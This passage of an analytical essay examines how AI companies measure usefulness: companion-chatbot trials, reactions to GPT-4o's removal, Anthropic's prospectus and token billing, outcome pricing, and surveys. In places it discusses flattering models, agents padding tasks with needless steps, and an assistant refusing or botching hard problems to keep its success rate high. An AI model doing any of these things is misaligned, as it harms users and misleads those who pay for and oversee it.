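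The OpenAI and MIT trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included one. For 21 days, its 183 participants either chatted daily with the companion app Replika or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their dealings with other people more. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit or harm.

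A larger experiment in Britain is more informative because the researchers varied how friendly the assistant was. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions. The warmest joked, disclosed things about itself and expressed interest in a relationship, while the coldest was formal and did none of these things. In the main trial, 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

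After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the friendlier versions and partly because they had come to like the colder ones more. Ratings of helpfulness differed by only 0.2 points on average, which could easily be chance. Because the engagement gap shrank, a one-week A/B test, like the ones Meta ran for its AI characters, would tend to overestimate how much people will like a friendlier assistant a month later.

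People became more attached to the assistants even as the appeal faded. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the friendlier versions, and it rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Those who had used the friendlier versions were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

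The researchers describe this as "wanting" without "liking", a pattern that psychologists also study in addiction. About 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. A larger group, 45%, came to both like and want it more, while 18% came to like and want it less, and the rest liked it more without wanting it more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more will develop wanting without liking.

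In most participants, wanting moved in the same direction as liking. This is some of the best evidence in favor of usage metrics, but "wanting" here means sadness at the end of a conversation. Participants had agreed to a session every weekday, so the experiment couldn't measure whether they would have opened the assistant on their own.

### What people missed about GPT-4o

ChatGPT's users lost access to GPT-4o in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied the reaction on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum as part of *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, an analysis of 137,154 posts by 89,346 users between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to find recurring topics in the posts, then looked for dates when a topic's growth rate changed.

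Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support began to grow faster around GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, as did posts about feeling attached to it or treating it as a companion. Over the three years, the forum had 2,253 posts on the first topic (about 1.6% of the total) and 2,926 on the second (about 2.1%), with only 364 belonging to both. Dai and colleagues calculate that a monitoring system using their method could have detected the growth by October 2024, six months before the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew.

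In the week after GPT-5's release, 1,332 posts complained about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. At least 406 of them, or 30%, involved therapy, companionship or another emotional connection. By OpenAI's count, such uses account for only about 2% of ChatGPT messages. The researchers take the difference as a sign of how much these uses matter to people. They acknowledge that people tend to post about things that are new or upsetting, so forum complaints should overrepresent emotional uses even if the average user cared little about them.

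The reaction was strong enough that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not a considered judgment that the new model was less capable. That is plausible for many of the posts, but some people may have been right that GPT-4o suited them better. On the forum, 20% of posts only about therapy told a personal story of benefit, compared with 5% of those only about companionship and 2% of all posts. These stories suggest that many people who came back for emotional support believed they had received it, though they can't establish that ChatGPT improved anyone's mental health.

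The Reddit data also can't show that GPT-4o caused the attachment, because OpenAI had introduced memory at about the same time and ChatGPT's audience was growing and changing. The researchers make no formal causal claim. Reddit's users are younger, more male and more educated than the general population.

### When a return visit is a good sign

Experiments with real products show that better answers can bring people back. Chai, for example, kept about a quarter more of its new users when it chose replies that users were less likely to reject.

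Evidence that people leave when quality drops is harder to interpret. The users who reportedly left ChatGPT in late 2025 may have preferred Google's stronger model, or they may have disliked GPT-5's colder personality. On Reddit, posts about companionship were more than twice as likely as the average post to complain that ChatGPT had recently become worse, while posts about therapy were less likely than average to do so. A company that loses users after an update can't assume that its answers have become less accurate, since they may instead have become less flattering.

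Usage is a fair proxy for how much an assistant helps when people can soon check whether an answer worked and can easily switch assistants if it didn't. A programmer who asks for a function can run it, and an accountant can see whether a formula gives the right total. If the assistant keeps getting these wrong, flattery is unlikely to keep them using it for long.

Even for practical tasks, the timing of visits can be a misleading sign of whether an assistant helped. Someone who gets excellent help with a tax return in April may have no reason to come back in May, and a 30-day retention figure would count them as lost. A student who has ChatGPT write their essays has a reason to return each week, even though they may be learning nothing.

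Usage is a poor proxy for the quality of advice about quarrels, business plans or health worries, because people may not learn for months, if ever, whether the advice was good. It is also a poor proxy for whether companionship helps. To find out, a company would have to measure users' loneliness, preferably comparing it with that of people who don't use the app.

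## Anthropic's prospectus and the sale of metered work

Anthropic, which makes Claude, earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text its models read and write. It could therefore impress investors with customer spending in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before listing its shares in November, even though Claude has a much smaller audience than ChatGPT. A company that charges this way has less reason than an ad-funded one to keep people chatting, but it can earn more if its models use more text than a job requires.

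### What investors learned

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. A week later the company added its third-quarter results, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion (a year earlier: $1.4 billion) |
| Customers bringing in at least $100,000 in 12 months | More than 11,900 |
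| At least $1 million | More than 1,900 |
| At least $10 million | About 250 |
| Smaller customers | About 40 million |
| Net revenue retention | About 900% |
| Revenue from metered use, January to September | 79% |
| Revenue from subscriptions, January to September | 21% |

The 11,900 large customers are about 0.03% of the total, but they supplied 74% of the past year's revenue, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. They paid an average of about $2.2 million each, compared with about $230 each for the other 40 million.

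Companies usually calculate net revenue retention by dividing what the customers they had a year ago pay now by what those customers paid then, so it can be high even when many customers have left. Suppose ten customers each paid $10,000. Five leave, four pay the same as before, and one now pays $860,000. Net revenue retention is 900%, although half of the customers have left. Anthropic may have lost very few customers, but readers can't tell from its net revenue retention. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the figure to customers who started small and expanded.

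Anthropic also disclosed that spending averages less than $75 a month per user among office workers who have Claude through their employer's Enterprise plan and don't write code, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Investors can read such a low figure as room to grow. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that this came to less than 0.1% of their expenses in the third quarter. "We are so early," the analyst Ben Bajarin said. Shareholders who buy for that growth will expect each worker to use Claude more, much as Meta's shareholders might expect each person to spend more minutes on Instagram.

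Sacra's long summary of the business includes no figures for Claude's active users or the time they spend using it. Anthropic may still report these numbers somewhere in the filing, but they would not make the company look good. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini.

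Anthropic was already emphasizing customers' spending when it was private. In a funding announcement, Anthropic (2025) cited run-rate revenue of more than $5 billion, 300,000 business customers and a nearly sevenfold rise in accounts worth over $100,000 in run-rate revenue. The prospectus has a stricter test for large customers, who must have spent $100,000 within a year. Under the earlier measure, a customer could qualify by spending $9,000 in one month, because that is a run rate of $108,000.

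Revenue is harder to inflate than a user count because somebody has to pay, but it can still include use that a company shouldn't want. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its policies or terms. Fried reports that some experts suspect much of this came from distillation, in which a rival queries a model a huge number of times to train its own. Anthropic therefore faces the problem Twitter had in 2018, when removing abusive accounts lowered the number investors watched.

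### Paying by the token

Anthropic bills metered customers by the token, or piece of text. Sacra lists the price of Opus 5.5, a model for complex work, as $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. A 500-token answer costs the customer one cent to generate, and a 1,500-token answer costs three. A business that needs a million answers a month would pay $10,000 for generating them at the shorter length and $30,000 at the longer.

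Agents, which work through a task in many steps, can run up much larger bills because they reread earlier material. Suppose an agent begins with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions. At each step it reads everything so far, writes 1,000 tokens and gets back 1,000 tokens of results.

| Steps | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost at full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 290,000 | 10,000 | $1.36 |
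| 20 | 780,000 | 20,000 | $3.52 |

Doubling the number of steps makes the task 2.6 times as expensive. (Anthropic gives a discount on text it has recently processed, which would lower both bills.) The ten extra steps may be worth $2.16 if the agent uses them to test its code and finds a serious bug. Anthropic earns the same amount if the agent uses them to reread files needlessly. The customer can see how many tokens the agent used, but often can't tell how many the job needed.

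Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who says customers are deploying more agents to complete more steps, with more tokens per task, and that the cost "flows into Anthropic". He was describing a healthy business, and he may be right, since people give agents harder work as the models improve. But revenue would also rise if the agents had become less efficient.

Anthropic's contracts for computing power could strengthen this incentive. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and it must make minimum payments however much capacity it uses. Once it has paid for capacity, it is better off selling almost any use of it than leaving it idle.

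Anthropic is currently short of computing capacity. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity it books years ahead. While capacity is this scarce, an unnecessary step by an assistant may use computing power that another paying customer needs. Anthropic would be more tempted to pad the assistant's work if it had idle data centers.

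Subscriptions also discourage padding, because longer answers cost more to produce while the monthly fee stays the same, as it does at ChatGPT. The same models serve subscribers and metered customers, so training Claude to be wordy would raise revenue from metered customers but also raise the cost of serving subscribers. This incentive to avoid padding weakens when subscribers reach their limits, because Anthropic can then sell them extra usage or a plan at $100 or $200 a month.

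### Cheaper tasks and larger bills

Anthropic claims in its prospectus that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor, Opus 5. If so, the company earns less from the new model for the same work, the opposite of what a simple theory of token billing would predict.

Checking the claim would require more detail, including which tasks Anthropic compared. The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens and their price, so some or all of the saving could come from a price cut rather than a more concise model. It also matters whether the reported cost includes failed attempts. If one model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, a finished task costs about $11. A model that costs $6 per attempt but succeeds only 45% of the time is 40% cheaper per attempt, but a finished task costs about $13. There is no sign that Opus 5.5 fails more often, but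 a customer would want to know its success rate.

A seller of tokens can also gain from lower costs if customers respond by ordering more work. If the cost per task falls 40%, customers need to run 67% more tasks for revenue to stay the same. Lorica thinks this is plausible for programming, since companies may build more software when it becomes cheaper to produce. He is less sure about insurance claims and contract reviews. An insurer's claims won't rise from 10,000 to 16,700 a month just because Claude becomes cheaper. Anthropic has less to gain from efficiency in such work, so more of the pressure to improve it has to come from competition.

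Recent results suggest that demand has so far grown faster than prices have fallen. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions in new model versions and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Some of that growth would have happened without the lower prices, so the figures don't show that the cuts brought in more revenue than they lost.

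Customers had been complaining about their bills since at least the spring. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, Sam Altman of OpenAI called corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Neither Altman's remark nor the survey is evidence that agents take needless steps, since a company can also save little because it chose the wrong tasks.

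A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is somewhat doubtful because Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.9 billion a month from April to June. The mistake would have made up about 13% of a typical month's revenue in that period, and a larger share earlier in the year. Smaller accidents of this kind are plausible, since an agent can keep running up charges while nobody is watching.

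Companies began looking at cheaper models and choosing more carefully which tokens to use for which tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Many can cut back quickly because they haven't signed long contracts. Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter mainly to models that had fallen behind rivals' in practical quality, though it also mentions a possible seasonal dip.

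This is a stronger check than any that a companion app faces, but it depends on what customers compare. A buyer who looks only at the price per token may choose a cheap model that needs three times as many tokens for the same task. OpenAI's growing revenue from businesses gives it much the same incentive as Anthropic has, so switching between the two helps only if buyers measure the cost of finished work.

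### Token counts on earnings calls

Some companies also present token volume itself as a sign of success. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in July 2025 that Google was processing more than 980 trillion tokens a month across its products. By the October investor call, the figure had risen by about a third, to more than 1.3 quadrillion. MiniMax similarly reported a sixfold rise in daily token use.

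Alphabet's token total could have risen by a third because a third more people asked questions, or because the same people got answers a third longer. It could also rise without anyone seeing more text, since many models now generate long hidden reasoning before they answer. Some of the tokens also go to the AI summaries that Google puts above many search results, including for people who didn't ask for a summary.

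OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, ranks them by token volume but warns that volume is not a direct measure of requests, users or spending. Sacra reports that in one week of August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Sacra connects the ranking to OpenAI's aggressive price cuts, which are a good way to increase volume.

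Token volume, like time spent, can rise when an assistant does a job badly. It is also a worse measure than Anthropic's revenue, because a company can increase token volume by giving tokens away.

### Promises about engagement and advertising

Anthropic has publicly opposed maximizing engagement. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave. The constitution says that Claude should not flatter people or encourage reliance that isn't in their genuine interest, and that people should return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion.

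The following month the company promised to keep Claude free of ads. It argued that advertising would give it a reason to optimize for time spent and return visits, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. It said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. Anthropic also used the promise as marketing, and Sacra notes that it was the subject of a Super Bowl campaign after OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT.

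So far Anthropic appears to have kept its promise not to show ads. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad tier, sponsored answers or audience product in the prospectus. But the promise costs Anthropic little, because it has far fewer consumers to show ads to than ChatGPT does, and ads could put off the businesses that provide most of its revenue. Keeping the promise is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if its principles became expensive.

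Anthropic could keep both promises and still profit from wasted tokens. An agent can run twenty steps when ten would do without flattering its users or making them want to come back, and they may never read most of what it writes. Developers can also build chat products on Claude, and Anthropic would earn more if one of those products kept people talking. The constitution's emphasis on serving people's real interests seems to rule out padding, but written rules don't guarantee behavior, as OpenAI found when it released a flattering model despite its own rule against sycophancy.

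Shareholders have limited formal power to push the company in either direction. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Investors have more influence through the share price, which will matter if Anthropic needs to raise more money. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about a sixth of what it has committed to spend.

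Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* expects investors' demands for predictable growth and profit to conflict with business customers' concerns, including costs and trust. EMARKETER suggests more hopefully that strong demand for Anthropic's shares may encourage other AI companies to put business productivity ahead of consumer engagement. OpenAI's decision in December to rank revenue above weekly users fits that prediction, but Greg Brockman attributed it to OpenAI's own plan to go public.

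There is no public evidence that Anthropic has set a target for tokens per task, chosen a release because it used more of them, or trained Claude to take extra steps. Outsiders can test for unnecessary steps more easily in Claude than in a companion app, because Anthropic's customers see their token counts. They could give successive versions of Claude the same jobs, count the tokens each uses, and check whether the longer attempts produce better work.

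## Measures that would reward usefulness

Suppose two assistants, Quick and Chatty, each have 1,000 users who bring them ten problems a month. Quick takes one four-minute session per problem and solves 90% of them. Chatty takes two six-minute sessions per problem and solves 80%.

| Per month | Quick | Chatty |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Total minutes | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Average daily users, if no one has two sessions in a day | 333 | 667 |
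| Problems solved | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Minutes per solved problem | 4.4 | 15 |

Chatty's owner could truthfully tell investors that people come back twice as often as they do to Quick and spend three times as long. Quick does better only on the last two rows, and somebody has to find out which problems it solved to fill those in. The server logs record how many minutes people spent, but not whether the landlord returned the deposit.

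### Charging for solved problems

In customer service, some companies already charge for each problem solved, so they have had to define what counts as solved. Fin, formerly called Intercom, sells an agent that answers questions from a business's customers. It charges the business $0.99 for each "outcome", which usually means a resolution. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or asks for nothing more for 24 hours after getting an answer. Fin charges at most once per conversation and cancels the charge if the customer returns to that conversation for more help.

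At that price, Quick would bring in $8,910 a month and Chatty $7,920 if both solved every problem. Chatty's owner would also pay for the computing power used in its extra sessions, which would earn nothing. Billing by the token has the opposite effect, because the customer pays for the extra text.

Fin's count of resolutions is imperfect, though, because it treats silence as success. By its own account, Fin bills for a frustrated customer who leaves, unless the software detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 45 say the answer helped, 20 leave satisfied without saying so, 15 give up, and 20 ask for a person. Fin would bill for 80 resolutions but have solved only 65 problems. If a redesign made it harder to ask for a person, and ten of those 20 people gave up instead, Fin would earn more by billing for 90 resolutions without solving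 any more problems, though there is no sign that it has made such a change.

Under these terms, the business pays nothing if Fin's last message is a clarifying question and the customer never replies. That is fair to the business, but it makes a guess more profitable than a question whenever Fin is unsure and the customer is about to leave. Meta's engineers found a similar problem with thumbs-up clicks, which users rarely gave to clarifying questions.

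A longer waiting period catches more failures. Zendesk, a competitor, waits 72 hours to see whether the customer reopens the ticket, according to *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?*, a guide from My AskAI, another vendor. Neither company's waiting period would catch a wrong answer about a warranty if the customer didn't act on it until a year later.

Businesses can check some of this themselves. Lynch, interviewed in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, says that Fin's users can see what it resolved and review it. But the business that pays may not want the same thing as the person asking. An insurer, for example, may save money when a claimant gives up, so it has little reason to object if that conversation is counted as resolved.

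Sierra, which also sells customer service agents, charges for a wider range of results. My AskAI lists resolved conversations, extra sales and "a saved cancellation", and says the customer has to agree explicitly. Agreement is a better test than silence, but someone who was talked out of canceling might have been better off canceling. Customers might also agree out of politeness, which often kept people in the companion-app experiments chatting after they had said goodbye.

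In an earlier post, Sierra argued that vendors who charge per employee license have a conflict of interest, because a good agent reduces the number of employees who need a license. Sierra has an interest in praising its own pricing, so its admissions are more persuasive than its praise. In *Outcomemaxxing* (2026), it acknowledges that outcome pricing is more complex than the alternatives in its operations, contracts and accounting. Outcome pricing works only where the software acts with little help and the result is clearly attributable to it. A refund meets both conditions, but most of what people do with a general assistant, such as an employee writing a marketing plan with Claude, meets neither.

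### Salesforce's work units

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has brought a new measure of AI work, the "agentic work unit", to its earnings calls. It introduced the unit on February 25, 2026, according to CustomerThink's *The Illusion of Value*. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) reports that the company presented the unit as an answer to "tokenmaxxing", the belief that using more tokens means getting more done.

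Salesforce is right that tokens measure how much an AI writes, not what it finishes. But its replacement, the Agentic Work Unit, has much the same weakness. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines a unit as one discrete task, yet its examples (a prompt processed, a chain of reasoning completed or a tool invoked) are steps in a task. If people send a prompt every two minutes, Quick processes 20,000 prompts a month and Chatty 60,000, so by this measure Chatty does three times as much work. An agent that looks up the same order three times would seem to earn three units.

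The company expects work units to grow faster than tokens as its software improves, which would mean more work for less money. But it could also make work units grow faster than tokens by splitting jobs into smaller steps.

Salesforce counted 1.6 billion units in the first quarter of its fiscal year, 111% more than in the quarter before. For the third quarter it reported 7.2 billion tasks, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period on a restated basis, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). A restatement makes two periods comparable, but the older published figures are then no longer comparable with the new ones. The usage figures don't seem to have swayed investors. The shares fell more than 10% after hours that day because the forecast for the next quarter was weak, Wheatley reported.

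Salesforce could publish a better measure, the number of resolutions customers pay for. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company, Salesforce has moved from charging per conversation to charging per action, and then, for a product called Help Agent, to charging only when the agent resolves the customer's issue. A count of paid resolutions has the same faults as Fin's, but a business that disagrees with the count has a reason to complain because it pays for each resolution.

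### Checking a sample of real tasks

An independent group could check success directly by drawing a random sample of conversations from users who had agreed to take part, removing their names, and having qualified reviewers judge whether the assistant solved each problem. With 1,000 problems and a success rate around 85%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, easily small enough to tell Quick from Chatty. If each review took half an hour and cost $60 an hour, the sample would cost $30,000. Reviewers with medical or legal training would charge more, but a large AI company could still afford them.

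Reviewers often can't tell from a transcript whether the assistant helped. They can run a piece of code, but to find out whether a cover letter got someone an interview, they would have to contact the user later. People with embarrassing problems may also refuse to take part in the review.

Companies already publish benchmark scores, which cost much less to produce than evaluations of sampled everyday use. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, points out that benchmarks are standardized and easy to repeat, but often overstate what models achieve in ordinary use and tend to cover tasks that are easy to score. Companies can also train models for a specific benchmark, which they can't do for next month's sample because they don't know what it will contain.

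A success rate can mislead even if every review is correct. Suppose 80% of the problems people bring to an assistant are easy, and it solves 95% of those and 50% of the hard ones, or 86% overall. A better model then solves 97% of the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones, and people trust it with more difficult work, so half their problems are now hard. The overall rate drops to 78.5%. A company protecting its rate could refuse hard problems, or answer them so badly that people stopped asking. Reviewers would need to report easy and hard problems separately and count refusals.

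### Time saved

Business customers often want to know how many hours an assistant saves. Somebody has to estimate how long the job would have taken without it, and people are bad at this.

In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them faster, misjudging its effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. An AI company that had only surveyed them would have reported a substantial time saving.

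The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 programmers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results point to a speedup, but both are also consistent with no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

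The true effect was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the study. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Some also worked on other things while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that its estimate was likely a bad proxy for the tools' real effect and began to redesign the study. As people come to depend on AI, it becomes harder and more expensive to run experiments that measure how much time it saves.

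Surveys are cheaper, so companies will probably keep using them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. One reason for the gap is that people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who uses AI to make five dashboards in an hour each, when each would have taken six hours by hand, appears to have saved 25 hours but has actually lost five hours if nobody needed the dashboards.

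Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Their estimates may have been more accurate, or they may have overcorrected. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about value instead of asking individual workers about speed. That seems sensible for an internal study, but a manager who has just bought thousands of licenses has a reason to overstate their value.

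### When there is no task to count

Most consumer use of ChatGPT is unrelated to work. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), put the share of non-work messages at 73% in June 2025. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed American users of AI tools for *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) and found that 51% didn't use them for work at all.

Some non-work messages still involve a task. Someone who asks how to remove a wine stain has a problem that an assistant can solve or fail to solve. In the American survey, 84% of users looked for information, 55% wanted practical guidance and 22% used the tools to express themselves. The 73% is a share of messages, so people who send many messages count for more than people who ask one question and leave.

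Still, it is hard to say what would count as a solved problem for someone who is curious about the Roman army or wants to talk about a divorce. If a company rewarded only finished tasks, its engineers would have little reason to make the assistant good at these conversations, and they might even make it hurry people along. The people who had such a conversation are the best available judges of whether it was worthwhile, so it matters a great deal when and how a company asks them.

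### Asking people later

A company could ask a random sample of users, a month after a conversation, whether it had helped, whether they had acted on the advice, and whether they wished they had spent the time differently. By then, users would be more likely to know how the advice had turned out, such as whether a business plan had failed. The pleasure of reading a compliment would also have had time to fade. That pleasure probably raised the ratings of flattering answers in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

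People who regret using a product may leave before answering questions about it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users regret their conversations. If 10% of the satisfied users reply to a survey and only 4% of the regretful ones do, the company gets 70 satisfied replies and 12 regretful ones. It would report a regret rate of about 15%, about half the true figure. Surveying only active users would be easy to defend but could make this error worse. Paying a small random sample of current and former users to respond would help.

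Regret is also an imperfect measure of bad advice, because people may regret a sensible risk that failed and be delighted with terrible advice that happened to work. A month is too short to discover some mistakes, especially in relationships, where the person may never hear the other side.

Social media companies have more experience with such measures than assistant companies do. YouTube, for example, added viewer surveys to its recommender after years of maximizing watch time. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues, working independently of Twitter, compared the posts its engagement-based ranking chose for users with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed. The ranking amplified angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts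 it selected. Reranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility but may also have reinforced echo chambers. An assistant tuned to what people say they want could have a similar fault, since people may sincerely want it to agree with them.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a review by Tom Cunningham and colleagues that grew out of a workshop of industry and academic experts, found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. It also found that companies can increase retention further by adding measures of quality and surveys about individual posts. A company that cares about retention therefore has a business reason to ask people what they think. The review also found that changes in ranking seldom affect well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

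### What people would need to be paid

Economists can value a product by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up, which doesn't require defining a task or asking whether people enjoyed the product. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users whether they would go without all AI tools for one month in exchange for a payment. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

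The share of people who accept at each price gives a demand curve. The researchers fitted this equation:

Probability of accepting $p = 1/(1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

The median user is indifferent at a price of e^(−α/β), where the probability of refusal is one half. The average payment people would need is the area under the refusal curve, up to $500. Multiplying this average by the number of users and by 12 months gives the yearly consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

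| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

(The paper also gives $2.27 for the 2025 median.)

By July 2026 the estimated total surplus had reached $183 billion, according to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* But the value per person had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users. A company that reported only its total surplus would have hidden this decline, just as a rising user count can hide people leaving.

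The total is large compared with worldwide consumer revenue from these tools, which the researchers put at about $14 billion for 2025. It supports the view that assistants do people a lot of good. But nobody in the survey lost access, and people may answer differently when they have something to lose. METR got a much higher valuation from technical workers, who at the median said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get much of the benefit. It suggests that a future survey take away some respondents' access for a month.

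The average also depends heavily on a few people. About 12% of respondents refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they would contribute $60 of the $124.50 average, while half of all users would give up AI for less than the price of a pizza. A company could therefore raise its average by making a small group very dependent on its assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate doesn't account for "digital addiction". They found that how often people used AI was the best predictor of how much they valued it. That could be because people used it more when it helped them, or because frequent use had become a habit they found hard to break.

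The survey is also less useful to investors because it asked about all AI tools at once. The researchers found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If each company instead asked what people would need to be paid to give up its own assistant, they would probably ask for much less, because most could switch to another. Someone who needs $100 to go without AI may need only $5 to go without Gemini. That $5 measures Gemini's advantage over its rivals plus the trouble of switching. Google could raise it by improving Gemini or by making it harder for people to take their saved conversations elsewhere.

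*PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants to talk with four assistants and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers told participants that they would pick one assistant at random and sell access at cost, but only to people who had bid at least that much. This discourages careless answers because participants do best to bid what they think the subscription is worth. For someone who values it at £3, a bid of £1 could lose them a subscription that costs £2, and a bid of £5 could leave them paying £4. However, participants bid right after a conversation, when flattery is likely to be most persuasive. A company could use the same method with people who had used its assistant for several months.

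### Who would define and audit the figures

The SEC expects a company to explain any metric it publishes, but it doesn't choose the metric. If each company writes its own definition, investors can't compare the results. For example, if a customer gets an answer on Monday and complains on Wednesday evening, a company that counts a case as resolved after 24 hours without a complaint will have counted this one, at least until the complaint, but a company that waits 72 hours will never count it.

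Online advertising has dealt with a similar problem. The Media Rating Council, an American industry body, defined a display ad as viewable if at least half of its pixels were on screen for at least one second, and it has independent accountants audit the companies that count such ads. This standard is low, but it is the same for everyone. Advertisers had a strong reason to want a common definition because they were paying for each ad. Businesses that pay for each resolution have the same reason, so customer service is the most likely place for an audited measure of usefulness to appear. Free ChatGPT users have no comparable bargaining power.

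An auditor of an assistant would need more access than an auditor of ads. It would have to draw its own sample of conversations, follow up with users, and keep the company from learning which conversations it had chosen. It would also need to protect the privacy of users who had told the assistant about their health or marriages. A company that hired and paid its own auditor could choose a lenient one, so investors or customers would ideally have some say in the choice.

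Companies would most readily disclose a figure that made them look good. If Quick's owner published its rate of solved problems, investors might wonder why Chatty's owner hadn't. That pressure works only if both companies have to use the same definition, since otherwise Chatty's owner could publish a figure based on a looser one. A company might also stay quiet because rivals could use a reported failure rate of 20% in their advertisements, lawyers could use it as evidence, and the company could be liable under the antifraud rules if the figure turned out to be misleading. Companies would understandably prefer a measure like the work unit, which has no failure rate and has so far grown quickly.

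### One measure or several

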